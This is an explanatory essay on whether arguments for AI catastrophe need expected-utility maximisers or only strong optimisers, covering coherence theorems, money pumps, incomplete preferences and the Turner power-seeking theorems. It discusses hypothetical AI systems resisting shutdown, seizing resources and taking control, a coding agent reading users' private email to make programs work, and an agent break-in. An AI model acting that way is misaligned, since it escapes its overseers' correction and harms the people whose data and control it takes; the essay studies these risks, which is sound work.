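# Do AI risk arguments need expected-utility maximisers, or only strong optimisers?

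## The question and the terms it uses

An expected-utility maximiser is an idealised agent from economics and decision theory. Its utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes it prefers, and it always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers. People who argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic have often modelled the AI as this kind of agent. They argue that if it were far more capable than humans and had a goal that differed from what humans want, it would pursue that goal at humans' expense.

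Critics answer that real systems are not expected-utility maximisers. Humans are not, and the critics see little reason to expect that the AI models companies train will be. Some of these critics still worry about AI risk. The pseudonymous writer DragonGod, on the LessWrong forum page *All of DragonGod's Comments + Replies*, holds that the conditions under which an agent must maximise expected utility do not apply to generally intelligent systems. DragonGod also holds that most of the catastrophic risk from AI lies in superhuman systems that act as agents. Such critics worry about systems that pursue goals effectively, pressures that favour systems which gather power, and humans losing out to AI in competition. They regard talk of expected utility as a distraction from these risks.

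The question is whether AI risk arguments depend on AI systems being expected-utility maximisers, or only on their being strong optimisers. There are several such arguments, and the answer may differ between them.

### Expected utility

Suppose someone can take €400 for certain, or a coin toss that pays €1,000 on heads and nothing on tails. They assign a utility of 0 to getting nothing, 60 to €400 and 100 to €1,000. The toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. An expected-utility maximiser would therefore take the €400, even though the toss pays €500 on average. If the chance of winning were 70 per cent, the gamble would have an expected utility of 70 and the maximiser would choose it. At exactly 60 per cent it would be indifferent, which is what the utility of 60 for €400 means. Utilities describe which gambles an agent would accept, and need not measure pleasure or money.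 In general, an option that leads to outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ has expected utility p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that an agent's preferences over gambles fit this pattern exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or counts them as equally good. The axiom allows ties. It does not allow incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs unranked without treating them as equally good.
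- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. The 60 per cent chance of €1,000 plays that part for the €400.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same chance of the same third thing does not change their order. Suppose a referee first tosses a coin, and on tails the person gets nothing whatever they chose. The sure payment and the original coin toss are now worth 30 and 25 instead of 60 and 50, and the sure payment is still ahead.

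The theorem does not concern what happens inside the agent, so a machine that looks up its next move in a table can satisfy the axioms without ever multiplying a probability by a utility. The theorem also applies only to agents that satisfy the axioms. *Why you must maximize expected utility*, a forum post that explains and defends the axioms, discusses why anyone should want to follow them. In *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz summarises a well-known answer, which is that if you do not maximise expected utility, your preferences violate an axiom, and that anyone whose preferences violate an axiom is disposed to make a sequence of choices certain to leave them worse off than they could have been. Philosophers call such a sequence a money pump.

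On a loose reading, the label "expected-utility maximiser" rules out nothing. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that, whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that rates that history of behaviour above every other, which would make its behaviour perfectly consistent. For example, a machine that only blinks a light maximises the utility function "blink the light". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022) devotes a section of *On expected utility* to whether being a maximiser is trivial in this way. DragonGod suspects that the arguments for consistency lose their force once the utility function ranges over whole histories, since no sequence of trades could then count as a loss.

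The blinking machine is harmless, so the risk arguments must be about a narrower kind of agent, one whose utility function ranks ways the world could turn out, in terms simple enough that anyone who knew the function could predict what the agent would do next.

### Strong optimisation and goal-directedness

A strong optimiser is any process that reliably finds options that score very high on some criterion in a large space of options, whether or not it has a utility function. A system is goal-directed if it chooses actions because of the outcomes they bring about, and adjusts when obstacles appear.

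Strong optimisation and goal-directedness can each occur without the other. Natural selection produced the eye and the wing from an enormous number of possible bodies, without foresight. A program that scores a billion candidate molecules and prints the best one is also a strong optimiser, but if the chemist throws the printout away, the program does not try to change her mind. A dog that wants a ball on the far side of a fence is goal-directed, since it runs along the fence, tries the gate and starts to dig, but it is a weak optimiser.

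Writers on AI risk do not all mean the same thing by "goal-directed". Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, uses it to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. This is stricter than the sense in which a dog is goal-directed. It comes close to describing a maximiser, because the agent must act this way consistently and do whatever makes those outcomes more likely.

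A year later Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, separated the two ideas ("x-risk" means existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable loss). She describes a spectrum that starts with a thermostat, moves to a thermostat that also controls the windows, and extends far beyond that to a system that keeps the room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research, influencing the culture and building a mining empire. Exact utility maximisation is computationally intractable, so every physical system falls short of it. Grace calls anything that pushes towards a goal without maximising a "pseudo-agent", and humans are pseudo-agents at best. Critics are strictly correct that no real AI will be an expected-utility maximiser, but the same is true of every physical system, so the dispute has to be about how close a system must come before the arguments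 apply to it.

Some pseudo-agents are far from being expected-utility maximisers. Grace imagines a machine made of a vast number of reflexes such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north", tuned until it reliably tidies a house. No part of it looks for new ways to tidy the house, so there is no reason to expect it to cope well in unfamiliar surroundings. It also has no tendency to make itself more consistent, unless one of the reflexes happens to push its thoughts in that direction. The machine does not choose anything in order to get a tidy house, although its designer chose the reflexes for that purpose.

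Between the reflex machine and the ideal maximiser there is room for a good many strong optimisers:

- A satisficer accepts any option that scores above a threshold instead of seeking the best. If only one option in a billion clears the threshold, it is a strong optimiser; if half of them do, it is not.
- A policy shaped by training, meaning a learned mapping from situations to actions, can perform extremely well because training kept whatever habits scored well, without any ranking of outcomes inside it.
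- A group of sub-agents, each with a veto, can search hard for plans that suit all of its members and still have no view on plans that suit some at the expense of others.
- A market steers steel, labour and grain towards uses that pay, out of countless possible allocations, and what it favours shifts whenever wealth changes hands.

A satisficer may choose a worse option over a better one if both meet its threshold, so it does not maximise the score. If the results of each option are certain, one can redescribe it as maximising a function worth 1 above the threshold and 0 below, which is the triviality problem again. A quantiliser, a relative of the satisficer, picks at random from the top fraction of the options that a trusted source would produce.

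*Contra strong coherence*, another forum post, is about the trained policy. It argues that sophisticated systems in both biology and machine learning carry out computations that correlated with good performance in the past, and that these habits, which the context switches on and off, differ in kind from a fixed final goal. DragonGod reads the alignment researcher John Wentworth as proposing sub-agents as a model of incomplete preferences. If one member of a committee of sub-agents wants speed and another wants low cost, the committee will accept a plan that is both faster and cheaper than the present one. It has no preference between a fast, expensive plan and a slow, cheap one, but it does not regard them as equal either.

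### Four arguments for danger

Grace's outline of the basic case has three steps. Superhuman AI systems are likely to be goal-directed; the outcomes they want will probably be about as bad, by human lights, as an empty universe; and enough such systems would be able to take control of the future, whether suddenly or by degrees. Several distinct lines of reasoning feed into those steps, and they do not obviously rest on the same assumptions. Four of them matter most here:

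1. The coherence argument: a capable agent will not make choices that leave it worse off for certain, so its preferences must obey the axioms and it must act as an expected-utility maximiser. An agent of that kind has a use for anything that raises the odds of the outcomes it prefers, which puts it in conflict with humans over control of the world.
2. The power-seeking argument: survival, money, energy and freedom from interference help with almost any final goal, so systems with very different goals have reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones, a claim known as instrumental convergence. A capable system with nearly any goal therefore has a reason to stop humans from switching it off or taking its resources.
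3. The flawed-measure argument: developers cannot measure exactly what they want, so they train and direct AI systems with a proxy, a measurable stand-in for it. A process that pushes the proxy hard enough will find options that score very well and are bad by the standard the developers cared about.
4. The competition argument: firms and states that hand more decisions to AI, or spend less on safety, get ahead of rivals that do not. The systems that spread are then the ones best at gaining resources and influence, and humans lose control even if nobody set out to take it from them.

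The best-known source for the coherence argument is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. It starts with a sceptic who asks how anyone could know that an advanced AI would reason with probabilities at all, since nobody has seen one. Yudkowsky answers that there are excellent reasons, beyond academic habit and mathematical convenience, to think about rational agency in terms of probability and expected utility. *There are no coherence theorems* replies that the theorem the argument relies on does not exist.

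Grace illustrates the power-seeking argument with two people, one who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Their goals are compatible, since everything could be a red cube, but if either project might fail for lack of energy, the two are rivals for it. She illustrates the flawed-measure argument with an AI whose sole objective is to maximise a company's revenue. It might serve the company well for a time, before it gathers enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that blatantly harm society.

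Unlike the others, the competition argument concerns the population of AI systems and the people who build them more than the inner workings of any one system. It is closely related to the unilateralist's curse, in which any one of several well-meaning developers can go ahead alone, so the most optimistic of them decides for everybody.

### Why the answer matters

Suppose a tester finds that an AI model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. This is reassuring if the danger comes only from something close to an expected-utility maximiser, but it shows very little if strong optimisation is enough. A model can contradict itself about which of three fruits it prefers and still be very good at finding the flaw in a bank's software. Humans are inconsistent in the same way, yet they have taken over most of the planet's land. Grace, who doubts much of the basic case, grants that people "seem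 enough like utility-maximizers already to be alarming".

The answer also affects what developers should build. Grace argues that economic incentives may favour systems far from the maximising end of the spectrum. Buyers want a system that does most of what they ask without side effects that outweigh its benefits, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who help the company in unforeseen ways. She adds that the market would probably still produce more agency than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on other people. In the world she describes, AI systems trade shares, direct traffic and try to make Walmart profitable. They plan and forecast, but they do not build nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because they never learned to behave that way. This world would seem fairly safe to someone who accepts only the coherence argument, but someone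 persuaded by the flawed-measure or competition argument would want to know how hard the systems pursue profit and who can still overrule them.

Grace's most useful objection here is that the basic case may use "goal-directed" in more than one sense. Its supporters offer several reasons to expect goal-directed AI: it is economically valuable, training may produce it by accident, and consistency is an advantage. Even if every reason is sound, each might support a different kind of goal-directedness, and none might support the kind that comes with a drive to control everything.

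The argument also needs more than the existence of some pressure towards consistency. Grace describes an agent that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a problem with how it values oranges and tries to fix it by valuing them the same as pears, but its preferences still run in a circle. Grace guesses that such repairs succeed more often than they fail, but says she does not know. She thinks the argument depends on two quantities that nobody can derive from a theorem: how fast such pressures change a given system, and how much goal-directedness, between a rock's and a perfect maximiser's, is enough for a disaster.

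## What theorems about consistent preferences prove

The coherence argument tries to get from an AI's competence to its danger by way of mathematics. It has four steps:

1. Any agent that does not act as an expected-utility maximiser will, in some situation, make choices that leave it worse off by its own standards than other choices open to it would have.
2. A sufficiently advanced AI will not make choices like that.
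3. So a sufficiently advanced AI will act as an expected-utility maximiser.
4. Expected-utility maximisers pursue goals, and a very capable system with a goal that differs from what humans want is dangerous.

Critics have challenged different steps of the argument. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah is willing to suppose that advanced AI will look like a maximiser, but denies that anything about its goals follows. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that anyone has proved the argument's opening claim.

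### A money pump in cents

Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, each strongly enough to pay one cent for the swap. It starts with an apple and pays a trader one cent to swap it for a cherry. It pays another cent to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for the original apple. It now has what it started with, minus three cents, and after a thousand such cycles it has lost €30.

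No utility function over fruit describes this agent, because the apple would need a higher number than the banana, the banana a higher number than the cherry, and the cherry a higher number than the apple.

The loss occurs only if someone offers the trades in the right order and the agent judges each offer on its merits, without remembering the previous round. Even then, the example only counts against circular preferences. An expected-utility maximiser must also rank every pair of options and weigh gambles by their probabilities, and those requirements need separate arguments.

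### Every policy maximises some utility function

Shah set out his reply in 2018 in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Take any policy, meaning a complete rule for what an agent does after each possible history of the world up to that moment. Write h for a history and a for an action, and define:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

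An agent gets 1 at each step where it follows the policy and 0 at each step where it departs from it. So the policy maximises U, and every policy has a utility function like this.

Shah assumed runs without an end, and the construction needs a small repair if a run can end early. If the policy takes the agent off a cliff at step three, following it gives a total of 3. An agent that stops at the edge gets 0 for that step, but gets 99 in total if it then follows the policy until step 100. Setting U to 0 for every step from the first departure onward fixes this.

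Shah gives three examples of agents that maximise a utility function of this kind: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action starting with the letter "A", and an agent whose action after each history was chosen at random beforehand. None of them seems to have goals. Nobody can exploit them either, since there is nothing they would pay to get. Even the fruit trader counts as an unexploited maximiser, because its U gives 1 to every purchase in the circle, so it valued what it bought with the three cents.

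Shah argues that even a twitching robot could be intelligent. It might have an excellent model of the world and know how to bring about any outcome, without any of that knowledge affecting its movements. He fully agrees that nobody would build one, but that is a fact about what people build, so anyone who relies on it is no longer arguing from the theorem.

Agents of this kind can also be useful. One program could trade shares purely for profit, and a second could have a utility function that gives 1 for copying the first when the trade is legal, 1 for doing nothing when it is not, and 0 for anything else. The second program is a perfect expected-utility maximiser. It trades as well as the first within the law and gains nothing by breaking the law.

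In a later comment, Shah described the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as a way to compress a record of an agent's preferences. With 10 outcomes there are 45 pairs, so a full record of which outcome the agent picks from each pair has 45 entries. If the choices are transitive, a ranking with 10 entries is enough. There are infinitely many gambles over those outcomes, but 10 numbers still suffice if the agent satisfies the theorem's axioms. The theorem doesn't restrict what those numbers are.

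He also asks readers to imagine a universe without chance, in which the AI can predict everything. If AI is dangerous in our universe, it should be dangerous there too. But an agent there never faces a gamble, so most of the axioms don't apply. The remaining requirement is roughly that its preferences not be circular, and it would be very strange if a takeover followed from that.

The construction matters less for an agent that stores an explicit utility function and calculates with it. Shah expects such an agent to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function has to be fairly simple for anyone to write it down. Some of his critics extend the point to all real machines. If an agent can receive any one of ten observations at each step, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible histories of a hundred steps, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. No machine could store a separate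 random action for each history, so most policies are physically impossible. The twitching robot is still possible, because it needs only a random-number generator wired to some motors.

### States and histories

Shah's construction works because U depends on the whole history. A utility function over snapshots, by contrast, depends only on what the world is like at one time. For the fruit trader, a snapshot records which fruit it holds and how much money it has. The trader began with an apple and, after three trades that it regarded as improvements, had an apple and three cents less. Its utility function would therefore have to rank having less money above having more. A trader with that ranking would throw its coins away, so if this one does not, no utility function over snapshots fits its behaviour.

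A theorem about snapshots also excludes many ordinary, sensible preferences. Grace mentions someone who pays to travel to Paris and then pays to travel home. Judged by snapshots, this person has done what the fruit trader did and is back at the start with less money, but they just wanted to spend some time in Paris. Preferences for keeping promises or never striking first are also hard to express in terms of how the world looks at one moment. A theorem about histories allows all these preferences, but it excludes no behaviour.

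The boundary between the two is not sharp either. If the state of the world includes a complete record of the past, each history ends in a different final state, so a utility function over final states can reward any behaviour.

*Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) examines the disagreement between Shah and Yudkowsky and concludes that Shah is broadly correct, although the issue is more complex than he suggested. Its author later lost confidence in the post's two definitions but still stands by its overall argument.

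Yudkowsky's defenders say that he never had arbitrary histories in mind. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, he usually states what the agent cares about before he asks whether it is consistent. In one example, Robert wants only to save as many lives in a hospital as possible. Suppose he spends €1 million to save one patient and turns down two others, whom he could have saved with the same money at €500,000 each. This kind of argument is sound, and it shows that someone with such a goal needs a consistent price for what he wants. But it assumes the goal, and doesn't show whether an intelligent agent must have a goal of that kind.

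Shah finds the same starting point in Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*, a classic paper on why AI systems would seek resources and protect themselves. Omohundro takes an AI to be a system that has goals and tries to accomplish them by acting in the world. He derives utility maximisation and the drives from that.

The choice between states and histories also affects the warning that a slightly wrong utility function would be catastrophic. Shah imagines a function that gives 1 to some histories and 0 to the others, and mistakenly gives 1 to a history in which he needlessly stubs his toe. That function is slightly wrong, but the error does little harm. He thinks the warning holds for errors about a high-level concept, such as whether people care that their experiences are real, which makes it a warning about slightly wrong goals.

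### Pressure on agents that already have goals

Grace accepts the logic of Shah's construction but thinks it doesn't address what people who worry about AI want to know, which is how likely various kinds of behaviour are. Consistency can make some behaviour much more likely without making any behaviour impossible.

She also thinks that explaining an agent's sequence of actions as consistent does not show that the agent is consistent. She gives the example of two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit and talk. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are standing still, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument.

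Her example of an AI in the second condition is Assistant-Bot, which buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for no more than the $5 membership offered. Assistant-Bot may just enjoy talking to the gym's sales program. But if it has separate internal preferences for a gym membership, a better membership and keeping money, and weights them differently in different comparisons, then it is wasting money it wants and has a reason to change.

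Grace describes three ways in which that reason could take effect. An agent might reform itself, its makers or training process might correct it, or consistent agents might outcompete inconsistent ones. She expects reform to leave an agent close to where it began. An agent that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls will probably settle on a price of about twelve. It probably won't start wanting to ride dolphins, or to make one particular sequence of red and blue purchases. Reform should also make agents more goal-directed on average, because an agent that wastes less pushes harder towards whatever it wants. She compares an inconsistent agent to a company that cycles through three chief executives, one of whom expands into textiles while the next cuts everything outside the main business.

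An agent can have odd preferences and still be consistent. If it values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days, it has no reason of its own to change, but its owner may have one. If the owner would never pay more than $13 for a red ball and the AI pays $15 because it is Tuesday, the two together have done worse than they could have.

Grace does not know how strong these pressures are. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become consistent and still choose inconsistently in the Allais paradox, in which many people prefer a certain prize to a larger, slightly riskier one, then reverse their choice when the chances of winning each shrink by the same proportion. AI Impacts makes a similarly limited claim that advanced AI faces some pressure to become more consistent, and arguably more goal-directed, if it is already minimally goal-directed.

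Shah replied under Grace's essay that he had meant his own post to attack a different part of the argument. His post asked why an intelligent system should have any goals at all, whereas Grace's essay asked why a system with weak goals should come to have strong ones. He thought her answer was sensible, though he did not know how large the effect was. In 2021 he found it questionable whether GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released the year before, cared about anything. Grace largely agreed. She thought the pull towards stronger goals was probably absent in a system with no goals. In a system with some goals, it might be strong from the start, or weak until the system was almost a perfect maximiser.

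The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a different complaint in the discussion under Grace's essay. She had moved the test of consistency from behaviour to inner preferences, but Ngo argued that nobody can say what an inner preference is in a real machine without going back to behaviour. He compared utility to health points in a video game, which fall when a character gets hurt, until the character dies at zero. One can prove theorems about health points, and real people do die of too much damage, but health points are little help to someone designing an artificial liver. Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, thought that a proof that doctors should triage patients by health points would still be a great step forward. Ngo accepted that it might help with triage, but he worried about people who design AI systems in terms of utilities as if they already knew what in the machine the utilities referred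 to.

An agent can also escape a money pump with a simpler fix than reforming its preferences. The fruit trader could adopt the rule "never buy back a fruit I have sold today". It would stop losing money almost at once, without ever deciding which fruit it likes best.

### Agents that leave some options unranked

Thornley uses a rule of this sort to argue against the opening claim of the coherence argument. He reviewed the results cited as coherence theorems and found that none shows that an agent will suffer avoidable losses unless it maximises expected utility.

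| Result | What it establishes | What the argument would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences over gambles fit expected utility exactly when they satisfy the four axioms | A reason why breaking an axiom leads to losses |
| Savage | A similar result, which also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | A reason why breaking an axiom leads to losses |
| Dutch book arguments | Someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability can end up accepting bets that are certain to lose money overall | A link from beliefs to preferences |
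| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | A link to preferences, and to losses |
| Complete class | No other policy beats a given policy in some circumstances and matches it in the rest exactly when that policy maximises expected utility for some probabilities, all above zero | A reason why preferences must be complete and transitive, which the theorem assumes |

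Shah objected that it is easy to write down a coherence theorem. For example, if an agent can name the sum it would pay to move from one world to another, for any two worlds, and no series of such moves can return it to its starting point poorer, then its preferences cannot be circular. Thornley agreed that this is a theorem, but it only rules out circular preferences, which is much weaker than showing that the agent maximises expected utility. It also assumes that the agent can always name a sum. Shah and Thornley agree that nobody can argue for AI risk from coherence theorems alone.

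Thornley doubts the completeness axiom. Adding a small bonus to one of two options shows whether an agent finds them equally good or leaves them unranked. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of €10 will take whichever pot gains a euro. But if they can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, they probably still won't be able to choose when the egg comes with a euro.

The usual money pump against unranked options needs only three of them. Take again the committee in which one sub-agent wants speed and the other wants low cost. It is choosing a delivery contract, and prefers one contract to another only if neither member objects. The options are:

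- Fast: two days for €50
- Slow: six days for €20
- Overpriced: two days for €55

The committee prefers Fast to Overpriced and does not rank Slow against either of them. It holds Fast, and a salesman offers to swap it for Slow. Its preferences allow the swap, so it may accept. He then offers to swap Slow for Overpriced, which its preferences also allow. If the committee accepts both offers, it pays €5 more for the delivery it already had.

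Thornley points out that the committee's preferences allow this result but never compel it. The committee can avoid the loss by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. It gave up Fast, so under this rule it can't take Overpriced, and it keeps Slow. By its own standards it loses nothing, since it never preferred Overpriced to Slow.

The proof shows that the rule never forces an agent to act against a preference, assuming that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades will come, and that it can work out what it will do later. Suppose an agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y, which is worse than X, and Z, which is worse than Y. The rule forbids Y, the better of the two. But by transitivity Z is also worse than X, so an agent that foresaw this choice would have kept X.

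The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who published money-pump arguments for all four axioms in 2022, rejects such rules. He holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, so an offer it refused earlier is irrelevant. That may be a good principle of rationality, but the coherence argument depends on a prediction about what machines will do. A machine with a memory can follow Thornley's rule, and would have a reason to. This also matters for the other three axioms, because Gustafsson's arguments for them assume that the agent's preferences are complete.

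John Wentworth had suggested a simpler policy in *Why Subagents?*, which is to trade only for something strictly better than what you have. The committee would then never give up Fast, so the salesman's scheme would fail. But suppose switching to Slow would give the committee the right to a discounted fast contract, two days for €45. Under Wentworth's policy it stays with Fast and pays €5 more than it needed to. Sami Petersen's formal work on what he calls invulnerable incomplete preferences avoids this loss by having the agent judge whole plans. The agent rules out any plan for which a strictly better one is available and follows one of those that remain. Here it would rule out keeping Fast, and could end with either Slow or the discounted contract.

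So an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid sure losses. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell later argued that such an agent would still have a reason to complete its preferences. Suppose that each morning, with equal chances, a courier offers the committee either a delivery ten hours sooner for €1 more, or one that is an hour later and €10 cheaper. The cost member vetoes the quicker delivery and the speed member vetoes the cheaper one, so nothing changes. If they agree in advance to accept both kinds of offer, both members gain, because on average their deliveries come four and a half hours sooner and cost €4.50 less. But the committee now acts as if it had an exchange rate between time and money, somewhere between ten cents and €10 an hour.

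The example generalises. Suppose the members can also choose between plans at random. If no change to a plan would make one member better off without making another worse off, then the plan maximises some weighted sum of the members' utilities. A committee that chooses such a plan therefore behaves, within that one problem, like an expected-utility maximiser.

But the weights need not stay the same from one problem to the next. The committee might act as if an hour were worth €2 when it deals with the courier and €8 when it books flights next year. If it plans for the two separately, it can avoid loss in each and still have no single exchange rate. One set of weights covers everything only if it draws up one plan for its whole existence. So the force of Wentworth and Lorell's reply depends on how far ahead an agent plans and how firmly its parts can bind themselves to a deal, neither of which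 follows from the absence of sure losses. Adam Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, also concludes that the argument from exploitation fails, but he thinks we can learn something about how to model advanced AI from the way it fails.

### Training on outcomes

The debate in the comments on Shah's post resumed in 2026, when one commenter wrote that the objection about histories had completely missed how the coherence argument works in practice. Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by strengthening whatever behaviour led to a good score. If the score depends on later outcomes, a system that pays to trade fruit in circles will score badly, and training will remove the habit. Evolution did much the same to animals, which mostly behave as if they ranked their desires. An agent could in principle value circular trades for their own sake, but training would remove that preference too. The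 commenter cited the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and thought it succeeded because the agents' choices were not hopelessly inconsistent.

Another commenter replied that the argument must first show that the agent cares about outcomes. It can then claim that a highly competent agent of that kind is dangerous, since survival and resources help to bring about most outcomes. Competence alone is not enough, because an agent might be perfectly competent at satisfying a desire to reject all planning and act at random.

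The same commenter accepted that training on outcomes is a legitimate way to supply the missing part. Developers already train that way, especially on tasks where a program can check the answer. The commenter strongly expects powerful future AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but knows of no airtight proof. The commenter thinks the possibility that they won't is important for people trying to make AI safe.

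The two disagree less about AI than about what counts as a coherence argument. An argument from reinforcement learning relies on how companies train their systems, so it would be just as strong without von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. It also does not require the trained system to be an expected-utility maximiser. Training removes waste that lowers the score, but it has no direct effect on gaps or oddities in the system's preferences that never come up in the tasks.

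Training may not remove every preference about how to act, either. Suppose a company trains a coding agent on whether its programs work, and the agent starts out reluctant to read users' private email. In tasks where reading the email doesn't help, the reluctance doesn't lower the agent's score, so it can survive any amount of training. Where reading the email does help, the agent will score better by reading it, and training will weaken the reluctance unless the company also grades how the agent got its results.

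## What theorems about power-seeking prove for systems that do not maximise

A coding agent that reads private email to get a program working may not care about email itself. According to the power-seeking argument, survival and resources are also useful as means to other goals, so we should be able to predict an agent's interest in them without knowing what those goals are.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), a preprint that defends a version of the argument, goes back to Omohundro's opening example from 2008. Omohundro wrote that, without special precautions, a robot built to play chess would resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself and take resources without regard for anyone's safety, although nobody had programmed it to. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the general claim that some things would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals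 and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

Neither version assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, and Omohundro derives this rather than assuming it. The first half of Bostrom's claim is about what would help an agent, which doesn't depend on how the agent makes decisions. The second half needs an agent that works out what would help and acts on it. A satisficer with a demanding threshold or a committee of sub-agents could do that.

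Carlsmith turned the argument into a chain of claims about the years up to 2070, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives six steps:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and agentic in the relevant ways.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
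3. It will be much harder to build aligned systems of this kind, whose goals suit humans, than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Instrumental convergence supports the third and fourth steps. Carlsmith applies it to systems that plan in pursuit of objectives and are strategically aware, which means they understand how power would affect their plans. Grace's house-tidying machine made of reflexes would not meet this demanding condition. But a system could meet it without ranking every pair of outcomes or weighing every gamble consistently.

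Some people object that humans seek power because evolution selected for it, and that AI systems will have a different history. Carlsmith replies that the argument doesn't rely on the human case, because power is useful for achieving objectives whether a human or an AI has them. He finds a stronger version of the objection more persuasive, which is that nobody was trying to make humans unambitious as they evolved, whereas AI developers can try to build systems without ambition, and this might not be very hard.

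### Power as a choice of futures

Alexander Turner, Logan Smith, Rohin Shah and two colleagues put the informal argument in mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). Shah also made the argument that the coherence theorems imply nothing about goals.

Their model is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for being in each state. Rewards shrink by a factor γ for each step of delay. A policy is optimal if no other policy collects more reward in total. The power of a state s is a measure of how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over the reward functions it might have:

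Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward an agent can collect from s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because power is about the future. The factor in front keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1.

Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, independently of the others. A robot that has shut down stays in one state forever, and its power is 1/2. A robot in a corridor can enter either of two rooms but must then stay there. It will get the higher of the two rewards, so its power is 2/3. With three rooms, its power would be 3/4.

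The theorem compares two actions that lead to separate parts of the model. Suppose the futures available after the first action include a relabelled copy of those available after the second. Then, for any reward function, at least as many relabellings make the first action optimal as make the second optimal. An agent that is shut down stays shut down, so any region where the agent can settle in some state includes a relabelled copy of that future. In this sense, an optimal agent avoids shutdown for most reward functions.

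The paper makes no claim about when large-scale power-seeking by AI might become plausible. It conjectures, but does not prove, that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

### Three outcomes and six goals

Hardly any trained system is optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaced the assumption of optimality with retargetability to see how much of the result remains. A decision procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if some fixed reshuffling of its parameters always moves its choice from the first set to the second. The parameters are usually the utilities it assigns to outcomes.

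Their example comes from the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, so set A contains only death. If he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple, which make up set B. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. The table shows the results for a maximiser, for a minimiser, which always picks the outcome with the lowest utility, and for a satisficer, which picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3.

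| Death | Cherry | Apple | Maximiser | Minimiser | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | dies | survives | even chance |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | dies | survives | even chance |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | survives | survives | even chance |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | survives | survives | even chance |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | survives | dies | survives |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | survives | dies | survives |

The maximiser and the minimiser each survive in four of the six cases. The satisficer is more likely to survive than to die in two cases and equally likely to do either in the other four.

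The proof matches each goal that favours death with goals that favour survival. If a goal makes the maximiser choose death, swapping the utilities of death and the cherry makes it choose the cherry, and swapping those of death and the apple makes it choose the apple. So each goal that favours death has two partners that favour survival, and no two goals that favour death share a partner. In general, if each goal that favours the smaller set of options has n such partners, at least n times as many versions of any goal favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. If going right leads to 500 times as many options as going left, the ratio is at least 500 to 1.

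In the theorem, "most goals" means most of the ways to assign one list of utilities to the outcomes, with each assignment counted once. The count does not measure how often a developer would choose a particular assignment or how often training would produce it.

Turner and Tadepalli prove the result for any procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the options. This includes satisficers and quantilisers that draw evenly from all the options, so the agent need not be a maximiser, but it still needs a utility function. The definition of retargetability is broader and also covers a machine that reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1.

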